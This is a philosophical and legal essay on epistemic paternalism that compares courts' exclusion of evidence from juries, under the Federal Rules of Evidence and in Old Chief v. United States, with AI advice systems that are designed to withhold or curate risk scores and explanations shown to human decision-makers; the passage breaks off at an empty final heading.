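# Epistemic paternalism, rules of evidence and AI systems that choose what human decision-makers see

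## What is epistemic paternalism, and how can an AI system practise it?

Epistemic paternalism is interference with a person's inquiry, without their consent, to improve what they believe or know. The philosopher Alvin Goldman brought the idea into epistemology in 1991. His main example was the jury trial, in which courts keep some relevant evidence from jurors because it might mislead them. Researchers have since built AI systems that similarly withhold advice when a model predicts that it would do more harm than good.

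A man on trial for burglary has an old burglary conviction, and the prosecutor wants the jury to hear about it. The judge keeps it out. The conviction has some bearing on whether he did it this time, but the judge expects jurors to give it far too much weight.

An official in the same courthouse has to decide whether to release a different defendant until his trial. She reads the file and enters her own estimate of the risk that he will commit another crime or fail to appear. A risk-assessment program has already computed a score for him, but a second model, fitted to past decisions, predicts that she will do worse if she sees it, so the system doesn't show it to her.

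The judge's ruling is ordinary courtroom practice. The blank screen is an idealised version of a system that Noti and Chen (2022) built and tested in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their 1,096 participants came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and were not judges or pretrial officers. The blank screen is an example of AI curation, an AI system's selection of which advice or facts a human decision-maker sees. Such a system's advice policy is the rule, often learned from data, by which it shows or withholds its advice in each case.

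### The requirement of total evidence

Both cases conflict with the requirement of total evidence, a norm that most epistemologists accept, which holds that a person's beliefs should rest on all the relevant evidence available to them. *The requirement of total evidence* gives the example of someone who has read one weather forecast online and knows that a second forecaster predicts something different. That person should not simply go by the first forecast.

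As stated, the requirement applies to the person forming the belief, whereas Goldman asked about the person who controls what the believer sees. Suppose X has to make up her mind on some question and Y controls the evidence that reaches her. The matching norm is that, from a purely epistemic point of view, Y should give X all the relevant evidence that Y can supply with negligible effort or expense. That point of view sets aside privacy, fairness and every other reason for withholding evidence.

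Goldman held that courts are sometimes right to depart from this second norm. Pritchard (2013) recounts in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* that Goldman read parts of the American rules of evidence as an attempt to protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents put dangerous toys out of a child's reach.

The exceptions make sense only because jurors are not ideal reasoners. Someone who gave every piece of evidence the weight it deserved could not expect to judge less accurately after seeing one more. Anyone who withholds relevant evidence to improve accuracy must therefore assume that the recipient will misjudge it. That assumption about the recipient may well be correct, but other reasons for leaving things out do not require it.

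### What counts as epistemic paternalism

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defended the practice at book length, and later writers mostly start from his definition. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets it out as three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. **Interference.** The act limits someone's freedom to conduct inquiry in whatever way they see fit.
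2. **Non-consultation.** The interferer does not consult them on whether to interfere.
3. **Improvement.** The interferer acts for the purpose of making them epistemically better off.

The judge meets all three conditions because she limits what the jurors can find out, does not ask whether they mind, and does this to help them get the facts right. The blank screen also meets them, at least if nobody asked the official beforehand.

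The third condition concerns purpose, so an interference that backfires is still epistemic paternalism, though probably an unjustified one. It also counts whether or not the recipient would have objected. Ahlstrom-Vij's reason for leaving out consultation is that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should accept help with it but tend not to see why they should accept it themselves.

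Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij define "epistemically better off" in terms of veritism, the view that true belief and the avoidance of error are the basic epistemic goods. For them, justification is worth having because it tends to lead to true beliefs. Pritchard thinks veritism is too narrow a standard for judging paternalism, even if it is correct about purely epistemic value. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a veritist must likewise say that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable method. But knowledge might still be worth more than a lucky true belief in other ways, such as in practice, which would give a paternalist reason to promote it. Croce would also count better understanding and the growth of intellectual virtues as epistemic improvements. The research on AI advice leans heavily towards veritism. Noti and Chen's two main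 measures score how close each prediction came to what the defendant actually did, so a participant who guessed well scores the same as one who understood the case.

Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, proposes several repairs to the definition. Someone who asks a friend's permission to interfere, hears "no" and goes ahead anyway has consulted the friend, and has surely acted paternalistically. Jackson therefore replaces non-consultation with lack of consent. (Croce reads the older condition broadly enough to cover this case, since on his reading it also catches an interferer who knows what the other person wants and disregards it. Consent puts the point more directly.)

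The change raises a doubt about the standard example. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, suggest that people who become jurors thereby consent to having some information withheld, as scientists do when they adopt a blinded protocol. This is more convincing for scientists, who choose their protocol, than for jurors, whom the state summons. Bernal and Axtell contrast such roles with hidden interference, where people do not know that anyone is interfering, who designed the practice or what it is for. An official who knows that her screen sometimes stays blank by design, and who agreed to use the tool on those terms, is in roughly the juror's position. If she thinks a blank screen means that no score exists, the interference is hidden from her.

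Jackson's other two amendments require the interference to be intentional and significant. Without them, the conditions seem to hold when a philosopher publishes a book, a professor assigns it, and students learn from it without having consented to its being written, though writing a book is hardly paternalistic. The significance requirement also excludes a talkative neighbour who shares more than people want to know. Jackson concedes that "significant" and "consent" both need further work.

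Software can be paternalistic without having intentions of its own, because the relevant intentions can belong to the people who choose what to train it for. People made that choice for Noti and Chen's advice policy, which is a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. They don't need to have a particular official in mind. Jackson points out that a government which walls off a dangerous part of a mountain hike acts paternalistically without thinking of any particular hiker.

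It is harder to say what motive epistemic paternalism requires. A judge who excludes evidence wants the jury to reach true beliefs, but mainly because she wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. Jackson observes that if the motive had to be purely epistemic, epistemic paternalism would hardly ever occur outside lessons on abstract subjects, and the courtroom would not be an example of it. If mixed motives are allowed, it becomes less clear what separates it from paternalism in general. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, includes the words "exclusively or not" in Ahlstrom-Vij's third condition, which allows mixed motives, and she classes the jury as a mixed case. An agency that installs a risk tool to get safer releases and fewer needless detentions has mixed motives too. Allowing mixed motives seems better for both settings, because the judge and the agency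 pursue good outcomes by trying to make somebody's beliefs more accurate.

### Steering without withholding

Goldman's definition covered only the withholding of evidence, which Jackson and Bullock both think is too narrow. A doctor can also interfere with a patient's inquiry by telling him a diagnosis he asked not to hear. A teacher can present two theories fairly, then dwell on simplicity, which favours one of them, and never mention explanatory power. The order in which people receive evidence often affects what they conclude from it. Bullock adds deception and coercion. Croce's example is a health department that makes clinicians use prediction models because it thinks clinicians overrate their own judgement.

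AI systems can steer people in some of these ways. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which AI-written comments to put beside a model's prediction.

When the algorithm is used to raise a decision-maker's reliance on the prediction, it mostly selects supporting comments, and when it is used to lower reliance, it mostly selects contrary ones. In one task, the model predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the algorithm's top three comments for encouraging reliance pointed to the person's professional occupation, male sex and private-sector job. Each comment might be sound by itself, but the selection steers the decision-maker.

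*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) considers a doctor who can run only a few tests and relies on an algorithm to choose them. The doctor may misinterpret the results of the most informative test, so the algorithm has to weigh how informative each test is against the gap between the doctor's model of the world and its own. Some tests must be left out because the doctor cannot run them all, but passing over a more informative test because the doctor would misread it rests on the same kind of judgement that the judge makes about the jury.

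### Withholding, summarising, refusing and abstaining

Most omissions by AI systems are not paternalistic. A summary of a 300-page case file leaves out most of the file because the reader has limited time. If the summary is fair and she can open the original, she still controls her own inquiry. But a designer who makes the summariser omit a document because they expect her to misread it is withholding that document from her. Burying it in an appendix for that reason comes close to withholding it.

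A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent withholds information to protect the people the user might poison, not to improve the user's beliefs.

A system can also abstain because its answer is uncertain. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) treats this as part of epistemic humility, which involves helping users see when an output is uncertain, outside the system's reliable scope or in need of checking. The judgement then concerns the system's competence rather than the user's. The paper also calls for epistemic access, which includes a user's ability to find out what omissions shape an output. A message such as "no score, too few similar cases" would partly meet both aims. If the screen is blank, the official has to guess whether there were too few similar cases or a model predicted that she would misuse a good score.

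Cost is another reason for leaving things out, and a single advice policy can combine it with paternalism. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing a piece of information in case *x* as

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*),

where *r*₀ is the expected error of a person deciding without the information and *r*₁ the expected error with it. They prove that the best policy shows the information only when this value reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls below zero, and it rises when the budget covers few disclosures.

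In an invented example, people err 20% of the time unaided and 15% of the time with the information, so its value is 0.05. If the budget puts the threshold at 0.08, the policy withholds the information because the money does more good elsewhere. If the information would instead raise the error rate to 30%, its value is −0.10, and the policy withholds it whatever the budget. Only the second omission is paternalistic, although both look the same to the person at the screen. The same distinction follows from Goldman's norm, under which Y only has to pass on what Y can supply at negligible cost.

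Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, build their adviser around a reliance model, which predicts how a person will respond to advice. Their model estimates the chance that a given expert will accept a recommendation that contradicts her first judgement. The adviser withholds advice when even its best advice would lower the expected value of the outcome, including the time experts spend on disagreements with the machine. This is epistemic paternalism if it withholds advice because the expert is probably right and the advice might change her mind. Withholding advice because she would reject it anyway, even if it were good, saves her time and leaves her beliefs as they were.

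Noti and Chen's system is a less clear-cut case than the blank-screen story suggests, because the reason for withholding predictions is expected misuse, yet the model never predicts misuse directly. They trained its advice policy on whether the algorithm's prediction or the person's had been more accurate, not on how people respond to advice. On that basis alone, the system would seem to be abstaining when its prediction is probably the less accurate of the two. But a poor prediction would do no harm to someone who knew how far to trust it. Noti and Chen argue for hiding such predictions because people are bad at telling when to override an algorithm, and they propose giving that job to the AI. In earlier experimental data, they found that seeing the algorithm's prediction made people's estimates worse in 32% of the cases where their own had been more accurate.

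### Four roles

Paternalism usually involves two parties, the one who interferes and the one who benefits. The courtroom and the risk tool each involve four.

| Role | Jury trial | Pretrial risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The jury | The official |
| Gatekeeper, who decides what the decision-maker may see | The judge | The advice policy, and the people who designed and installed it |
| Source of the evidence | The prosecutor who offers the old conviction | The algorithm that computes the score |
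| People the decision affects | The defendant, victims, the public | The defendant, possible victims, the public |

Pritchard notes, following Goldman, that defendants benefit most when a court keeps evidence from jurors. In Bullock's terms, this paternalism is at least partly indirect, because it restricts one person for the benefit of another. The same is true when an AI system limits what an official sees as she decides whether to release a man from custody.

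In court, one person supplies evidence and another decides whether to admit it. Noti and Chen partly preserved this separation by keeping the risk algorithm apart from the policy that determines when to show its score, so that the score would remain the algorithm's best estimate and not a figure adjusted to influence the reader. Wolczynski and colleagues' model jointly learns what to recommend to a particular expert and when to recommend nothing, and may give up accuracy on some decisions to add more value on others. The same model therefore produces the advice and controls whether the expert sees it.

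## When is it justified to withhold evidence for someone's own epistemic good?

A judge who hides an old conviction from a jury to help it find the truth may still make a wrong verdict more likely. Goldman thought that withholding evidence should be judged by whether it leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer errors than they would otherwise have. Most later writers agree that these results matter, but disagree about who can predict them and whether better beliefs justify overriding someone's choices.

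### Goldman's test

The test applies to general practices, such as a rule of evidence, so a practice can pass it while doing harm in some cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 juries hear burglary cases against men with old burglary convictions. If the juries know about the convictions, 80 reach the right verdict. If judges exclude the convictions, 15 of the other 20 juries also get it right, because the convictions no longer mislead them, but 10 of the 80 get it wrong without that evidence. The number of right verdicts rises from 80 to 85, so the rule passes the test despite the 10 new mistakes.

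The result of withholding evidence depends on the audience's abilities and on the controller, who may withhold the wrong things. Goldman therefore held, in a passage Croce quotes, that any particular instance of epistemic paternalism needs "grounds for taking the agent to be an expert".

Goldman also applied the idea outside the courts. According to Jackson, his other examples include rules against deceptive advertising and health classes that give drug dealers no time to argue that drugs are safe. Goldman also discussed keeping creationism out of schools, though he admitted that constitutional limits on religious teaching complicate that case.

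Jackson points out that Goldman asked only whether these practices are justified epistemically. A practice could meet that standard and still be wrong because it restricts people's freedom. Even Goldman's narrow question assumes that epistemic norms apply to actions, such as handing over a file, as well as to beliefs, and several philosophers deny that they apply to actions.

### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

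Ahlstrom-Vij argues that we can't rely on people to correct for their biases if we warn them instead of withholding evidence, because people who are overconfident about their judgement will also be overconfident about whether it needs correcting. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One’s Own Good*, gives the example of a recruiter who has become biased against women without realising it. If his colleague told him, he would probably deny it or be unable to change, so she removes the applicants' identities from the CVs before he reads them.

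That people need help doesn't show that any particular interference is justified. Ahlstrom-Vij proposes two conditions which he thinks are jointly sufficient.

The **burden-of-proof condition** requires the interferers to make a case, from the available evidence, that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit compared with the relevant alternatives. For example, a hospital that makes its doctors use a statistical model for diagnosis would need evidence that they diagnose better with the model than without it, and better than they would with alternatives such as extra training or a model they were free to ignore.

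The "everyone" condition is demanding. Jackson, in *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology*, describes it as requiring good reason to believe that the interference leaves nobody epistemically worse off and at least one person better off. Suppose that 90 of the hospital's 100 doctors improve with the model and the ten best diagnosticians get worse. Average accuracy may go up, which would satisfy Goldman, but if the hospital can tell from its records who the ten are, it can't claim that they are likely to benefit. By contrast, nobody could have identified beforehand the ten juries that lost a correct verdict, and every jury's chance of being right rose from 80% to 85%. I think the condition has to concern people's prospects, since hardly any general rule turns out to help everyone. Croce supports this reading, explaining that Ahlstrom-Vij has large-scale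 practices and statistical likelihood in mind.

Croce also thinks requiring statistics is too demanding in everyday cases. A parent who hides a joke history book from a child has no data, but can have good reasons to believe the child will be better off without it.

The **alignment condition** requires that non-epistemic reasons, such as fairness, privacy or trust, either favour the interference too or have no bearing on it. The judge's concerns for accuracy and for fairness to the defendant both favour excluding the burglary conviction. Ahlstrom-Vij's example of a failure, which Bullock quotes, is a government that controls the news and schools so completely that it can remove all misleading information from public life. Citizens might end up with far more accurate beliefs, but there are strong reasons not to let any government have that much control. The condition can also fail on a small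 scale. In one of Croce's variations, the biased recruiter is already suspicious of his colleagues, and secretly blinding the CVs would destroy what trust he has left.

Ahlstrom-Vij prefers alignment to weighing because it is often unclear how to compare a gain in accuracy with a loss of something else. An interferer who checks for alignment only has to know whether each reason counts for or against interfering.

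Bullock replies with the case of Daphne, who took a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease and then became pregnant. She tells her doctor that she doesn't want the result. It shows that she is not a carrier, so none of her children will have the disease, but she is growing more anxious as she prepares for the worst. Telling her would override her wishes about her own pregnancy, so the alignment condition forbids it, but Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm.

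Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that exceptions exist but regards them as unusual. Bullock answers that the conflict arises whenever someone interferes with a person for that person's own good, because people have a claim to decide whether others interfere with them. If she is right, anyone who interferes for this reason must weigh the benefits against that claim, however hard the comparison is.

### Who should be allowed to interfere?

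Croce argues that expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify interfering. He imagines a distinguished mathematician whose student is working through a famous, long-solved problem because he wants to understand it. She tells him the solution. She is an expert and has given him a true belief, but she has spoiled the exercise. The recruiter's colleague knows no more about recruitment than he does, but she is the right person to step in because she has noticed his bias and found a way round it.

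Croce requires the interferer to be better placed than the other person on the matter at hand, not necessarily an expert. This may only mean lacking a particular bias. The decision to interfere must also come from competent judgement, not luck. A doctor who gives a patient unwanted good news from someone else's test report fails this requirement, even if the patient's own result happens to be identical. Finally, the interferer must be sensitive to what the other person needs and can use, and wise enough to see when other considerations should take priority.

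Goldman could accommodate much of this. His test already accounts for the audience's abilities, so he could say that the relevant expertise includes knowing how evidence will affect the people who receive it. A judge would then need to know about jurors as well as burglary.

Croce extends his account to institutions, though he calls this a first attempt. An institution has no character of its own, but the people who design its procedures can be sensitive to the needs of those who must follow them, and the procedures can reflect that sensitivity. He adds that the task gets harder as more people are affected.

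Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, concludes that nobody can safely use censorship or bans on speakers to protect a whole society from false information about Covid-19. He cites some evidence that such measures work, including a finding that the sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. But only governments and large companies have the power to act on this scale, and Aird argues that neither can be relied on to serve people's epistemic interests. Social media companies profit from keeping users on their sites, which false stories help them do, and governments have often misled their own citizens.

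Aird imagines a government that acquires censorship powers to fight a pandemic, uses them well, and later turns them on journalists who expose its corruption. One reply is that censoring critics isn't epistemic paternalism, because the government isn't trying to improve anybody's beliefs. Aird grants that this may be true by definition but thinks the danger remains, since the government has these powers only because of the paternalistic policy.

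Aird's conclusion that Covid falsehoods "cannot be effectively combatted" is too strong, since he accepts that there are other ways to fight them. His worry is also strongest against a broad and lasting power over what the public can read, and less so against a judge's ruling on a conviction, which covers one trial. Goldman shared some of this worry. Aird quotes him as saying that history gives us reasons to be very cautious about state control of information.

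### What the controller has to know

Even a well-meaning expert may not know enough about the person from whom they are withholding evidence. Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that withholding one piece of evidence can have epistemic spillovers, which are unintended effects on what someone believes about a different question.

He illustrates this with a murder. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Mustard also knows that Scarlett was seen leaving the mansion that evening, and that she and Green had a bitter divorce. Peacock has heard about the divorce, and Mustard expects her to make too much of it. So he tells her about the evidence against Wadsworth and doesn't mention that Scarlett was there. Peacock correctly concludes that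 Wadsworth did it.

But Peacock knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts she needs to pay off soon. If Peacock had also known that Scarlett was at the mansion, she would have worked out that Scarlett was part of the fraud. Mustard protected Peacock from a mistake about the murder, but in doing so he also kept her from learning the truth about the fraud.

Whether Peacock is better off overall depends on what she would otherwise have believed. If she would have decided that Scarlett was the killer, Mustard has saved her from a serious error, and the two effects have to be weighed against each other. If she would only have been somewhat less sure about Wadsworth, she has probably lost more than she gained. Mustard could not tell which, because however much he knew about the murder, he would also have needed to know everything relevant that Peacock knew.

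Spillovers could also be good, since evidence that misleads someone about one question may mislead her about others. Joshi expects them to be mostly bad, because people usually read new evidence correctly even if they misread it on particular questions. He also thinks the interferer is partly responsible for the harm. If Peacock has nothing to report to the authorities and they convict an innocent person, Mustard is partly to blame.

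The problem is worst for public policy, where a single fact can bear on questions in several fields. A climate scientist may know that a finding would mislead people about the climate without knowing what it would teach them about economics, which is outside her expertise. Joshi suggests the less drastic approach of sharing the misleading finding and telling people that researchers have already taken it into account.

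Joshi is less worried about trials, because the verdict matters far more than anything else the jurors might have learned, and they can look into whatever they like once the trial is over. That answers the worry about side issues, but spillovers can also affect the verdict. Suppose the defendant's accomplice in the old burglary is now the main witness against him, and the records of that case show that the accomplice lied to the police. Excluding everything about the old case would also hide a good reason to doubt the witness. The judge is better placed than Mustard to notice this because she knows what evidence the jurors will hear in court, though she doesn't know everything they already know or believe.

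Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, raises a similar difficulty about people's interests. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both hold that a true belief benefits someone only if it bears on a question that interests her. Simpson imagines overhearing a woman in a library who wants to read about the Vietnam War, and hiding an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. This may help her, but interests change during an inquiry, and the flawed book might have been a good place to start on a neighbouring topic that turns out to fascinate her. Asking her is the simplest way to find out whether hiding the book would serve her interests.

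People's states of mind matter too. A chess coach knows more than his pupil about openings and endgames, but she may know better than he does whether she can take in anything new today or should go over what she has already learned. Simpson argues that consulting people usually gets them more of the truth, whether or not it is also respectful.

Consultation won't help much with someone like the recruiter, who would deny his bias. Simpson also acknowledges Ahlstrom-Vij's more general answer that if it is hard to benefit people without consulting them, the burden-of-proof condition already rules out most attempts to do so. He disagrees with others about how easily that condition can be met. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests, for example, that students might form more accurate beliefs from the simple message that all drugs are bad than from a full account of the risks. Simpson wonders how many people have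 come away from such lessons with false beliefs about the safety of alcohol and prescription painkillers. He accepts excluding evidence from trials, where the question jurors must answer is fixed in advance and doesn't change with their curiosity.

A controller can also mistake a reasonable difference of opinion for an error. Jackson defends epistemic permissivism, the view that two people with the same evidence can sometimes rationally reach different conclusions. One may be more willing to risk a false belief to gain a true one, or they may disagree about which explanation fits best. A judge who expects some evidence to lead jurors to a conclusion she thinks is wrong may only be expecting them to weigh it differently than she would. If she withholds it, she may prevent them from thinking of an explanation she has missed.

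This doesn't protect jurors who make arithmetic mistakes or reason from prejudice, and Jackson doesn't claim that it does. A controller could also point to a record of results, if there is one. Evidence that juries convict more innocent people when given a certain kind of information supports withholding it much better than a judge's impression that jurors would read it oddly.

### True belief and understanding

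Pritchard argues that a paternalist should care about people's understanding as well as the accuracy of their beliefs. Understanding takes more work to acquire than a true belief. A child whose parents tell him that faulty wiring burned the house down knows why it happened, in a sense, but he doesn't understand it until he grasps how faulty wiring can start a fire. Pritchard thinks that understanding is an intellectual achievement and that such achievements are part of a good life.

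The aims of true belief and understanding can conflict. A fact might make someone doubt several things she rightly believes, even though she has to come to terms with it before she can understand her situation. A veritist would hide the fact to protect her true beliefs, whereas someone who valued understanding more might show it to her and accept that she will make some mistakes.

In a trial, the veritist has a good reply. The defendant needs the jury to reach the right verdict, and the jurors' deeper understanding doesn't help an innocent person they convict. The reply is weaker where the same person will face similar questions again. An official who sees only the advice that improves her decision today may learn less about when the advice goes wrong, and could be less accurate next year. Pritchard makes the related point that paternalism which promotes understanding may reduce people's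 autonomy at first but increase it in the long run.

### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock asks why a gain in knowledge or understanding should justify interfering with anyone. She sees two possible answers and thinks both are bad for epistemic paternalism.

The defender might say that knowing more improves people's wellbeing. But then epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism, with knowledge as one benefit among many, and singling it out is as arbitrary as having a special theory of paternalism for dental health. Ordinary paternalism can also favour making people's beliefs worse. If exaggerating the dangers of drugs kept people away from them, or a placebo worked only because the patient misunderstood it, concern for wellbeing would count in favour of the deception.

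The defender might instead say that knowledge is valuable whether or not it makes anyone's life better. In response, Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in quantum mechanics and no use for it. Even if he wakes up knowing more, he would be right to complain, because the gain in knowledge seems too small to outweigh his right to decide what happens to him.

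Croce replies that some epistemic gains outweigh that right because they make people more autonomous. He describes Sarah, who grew up in a community that believes conspiracy theories about the CIA and has asked her friend Mary not to talk about the subject. Mary invites her to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories anyway, along with articles on how closed communities shut such evidence out. Croce thinks this interference is justified, even if it leaves Sarah unhappier, because she is now better able to judge for herself. The physics lectures remain unjustified because they don't make the sleeper more autonomous.

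Croce sees a difficulty with this. Bullock's dilemma concerns people who are competent to run their own inquiries, and the more bias or upbringing has damaged someone's judgement, the less clearly she is competent. But he thinks the interference is justified whether or not Sarah counts as competent.

His argument offers less support for withholding evidence. Mary gave Sarah information and left her to think about it, whereas blinding the CVs protects one set of decisions but leaves the recruiter no better at judging applicants if he never finds out about it. Jackson suggests another exception to Bullock's argument, for cases where some influence is unavoidable. A doctor who describes several treatments has to mention one of them first, so she may as well choose the order that helps the patient understand. This exception doesn't cover withholding information that the doctor could have included.

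Defenders of epistemic paternalism might do better to accept that it is a kind of ordinary paternalism. The theory would no longer be distinctive, but this wouldn't undermine the justification for particular practices. The objection that this view permits useful lies is also weaker where good outcomes depend on accurate beliefs, as they usually do in a trial.

### Is the jury case paternalism at all?

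Bullock's argument about personal sovereignty applies to decisions that mainly affect the person making them, whereas a verdict mainly affects someone else. Jurors may reasonably object to strangers playing them physics lectures in their sleep, but they have no comparable right to decide another person's guilt however they choose. Croce similarly argues that even if the biased recruiter's colleague may not interfere for his own good, she may interfere to protect the applicants, who have a right to fair treatment.

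This makes it easier to justify keeping evidence from jurors, but it makes the practice look less like paternalism. Pritchard regards it as genuine paternalism even though defendants are the main beneficiaries. But later in the article he distinguishes paternalism that values better beliefs for their own sake from a "quasi-epistemic" kind that values them only as a means to something else. A judge who cared about accurate beliefs only for the sake of justice would be practising the second kind.

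Jackson tests which of the judge's mixed motives comes first by imagining a case in which false beliefs would lead a jury to convict the guilty and free the innocent. The judge would probably not correct those beliefs, which suggests that accuracy is not the judge's main aim.

Excluding evidence seems paternalistic mainly in its method. The judge controls what jurors see because she doubts their ability to handle it, as a paternalist would, but she does so chiefly for other people's benefit.

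How to count the results depends on the rule's purpose. In the invented example, excluding old convictions corrected 15 verdicts and made 10 others wrong. Since a conviction on the record mostly makes a jury readier to convict, we can suppose that the 15 were innocent defendants who would have gone to prison and the 10 were guilty defendants who went free. If the numbers were reversed, so that the rule saved 10 innocent defendants and freed 15 guilty ones, juries would get 75 verdicts right with the rule and 80 without it, and the rule would fail Goldman's test. A court that considers it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one could still have good reason to keep the rule, but it could not claim that the rule helps jurors find the truth.

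## How do rules of evidence keep relevant material from juries, and why?

In American federal courts, jurors may normally hear any relevant evidence, a rule close to Goldman's norm for people who control evidence. A judge who keeps an old burglary conviction from the jury is making an exception to this rule. Many of the exceptions have nothing to do with doubts about jurors, so they are not epistemic paternalism, even though they also leave jurors with less evidence.

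### The main rules

Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, as in force from December 1, 2024 (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), sets a low threshold for relevance. Evidence need only have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. An old burglary conviction is therefore relevant in a burglary trial, because people who have committed burglary before are more likely than others to do it again. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule excludes it.

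Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value, which is how much it should change the probability of a disputed fact. These dangers include delay, repetition, confusion and unfair prejudice. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to move a decision on an improper basis or by more than it should. The word "substantially" favours admission, since evidence that is slightly more dangerous than useful still goes to the jury. According to the committee note reprinted in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), the judge should also consider whether a limiting instruction (a direction to jurors to ignore evidence or use it for one purpose only) would work.

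Rule 404 bars prosecutors from using a defendant's past crimes to show that he has a bad character and therefore probably committed the crime he is charged with, but they may use the same crimes for another purpose. If he was convicted of a burglary that involved an unusual home-made tool, and the new burglar used one just like it, the old conviction could help to identify him. A defendant can also lose some of this protection by offering evidence of his own good character, which the prosecutor may then rebut. Since 1995, Rule 413 has let jurors hear about a defendant's other sexual assaults when he is on trial for sexual assault, and Rule 414 has done the same for child molestation.

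Past convictions can come in by a different route if the defendant testifies. Rule 609 lets the other side use a witness's convictions to suggest that he may be lying, and the test depends on the conviction:

| Conviction of a defendant who testifies | When jurors hear about it |
|---|---|
| Crime involving dishonesty, such as fraud | Always, if it is recent enough |
| Other crime punishable by more than a year in prison | If its probative value outweighs the prejudice to him |
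| Either kind, more than ten years after conviction or release | Only if its probative value substantially outweighs the prejudice |

The burden in the last two rows is the reverse of Rule 403's, so a close case favours exclusion. A man with a burglary record may therefore have to choose between giving his side of the story and keeping his record from the jury. (The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended an amendment to Rule 609 in May 2026, too late for it to take effect that year.)

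Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If a neighbour told a police officer that she saw the defendant on the fire escape, the officer generally can't repeat this in court to prove that he was there. The rules contain more than twenty exceptions, including ones for business records and for remarks people make in the shock of an event. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective December 1, 2026, that widens one existing exemption from the ban. When a witness's testimony contradicts something she said earlier, the amendment lets jurors treat the earlier statement as proof, even if she wasn't under oath when she made it.

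Under Rule 702, before an expert testifies, the side calling the expert must show the judge that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge is not bound by most of the rules when making all these decisions, so she usually sees the material she keeps from the jurors. As far as practicable, she must also prevent anyone from hinting to them that it exists.

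### Old Chief's conviction

Officers arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight in which somebody fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a gun in a violent crime, and possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. The third charge made his conviction for a 1988 assault, which seriously injured a man, part of the case. Lempert (2001) points out in *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* that the conviction would have been inadmissible if Old Chief had faced only the other two charges.

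Old Chief offered to admit that he had a conviction of the kind that barred him from having a gun, so that the jurors would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused the offer, and the trial judge allowed the refusal. The jurors saw a court record that named the victim, described the injury as serious and gave his five-year sentence. They found Old Chief guilty on every count.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse the decision upholding Old Chief's conviction. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, accepted that the name of the earlier crime was relevant, so the Court had to decide whether Rule 403 required the judge to exclude it. He saw two risks in naming the earlier crime. Jurors might infer that a man who had assaulted someone before had probably done so again, or they might convict him because he seemed dangerous, whether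 or not he had committed this crime.

The justices then had to decide whether a judge weighing this danger should consider the value of the record by itself or compare it with other ways of proving the same thing. Souter objected that the first approach would let a party offer the most inflammatory proof available, knowing it could fall back on something milder if the judge excluded it. He therefore held that a judge should discount the value of evidence when a safer substitute proves the same point. Old Chief's admission would have proved everything the gun law required about his past, so the record added only the risk of prejudice.

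This did not give defendants a general right to keep out damaging evidence by admitting what it would prove. Souter thought that prosecutors are usually entitled to tell the whole story of a crime, partly because vivid detail helps jurors to face the duty of convicting someone. Jurors may also hold missing evidence against the prosecutor, for example if the charge involves a gun and nobody produces one. This is an inference from silence, a decision-maker's guess about what was withheld and why. But Souter reasoned that an old conviction is not part of the story of the new crime, so omitting its name leaves no gap in that story.

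Justice O'Connor disagreed. She argued that jurors might well wonder why nobody would tell them the name of the crime, or why it was illegal for this man to own a gun when so many Americans do. She also argued that the prosecutor was proving an element of the offence, which Congress had defined to include a past crime, rather than trying to show bad character. She thought a limiting instruction could deal with any remaining harm.

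The instruction in this trial was a poor example. The judge told the jurors to consider the conviction only in deciding whether to believe Old Chief as a witness, but he had not testified. The judge also told them not to treat the conviction as evidence of guilt. If they had obeyed, they would have had to acquit him of the gun charge that depended on it. O'Connor nevertheless presumed that they had followed the instruction.

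Souter's conclusion that the record added nothing useful also depends on ignoring what the record suggests about character. A past assault tells jurors something about the assault charge that an unnamed felony doesn't, but the U.S. Supreme Court left this out of the comparison because Rule 404 forbids jurors to reason that way. The decision therefore combines a worry that jurors will give a past crime too much weight with a rule against giving it any weight as evidence of character.

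### When exclusion brings jurors nearer the truth

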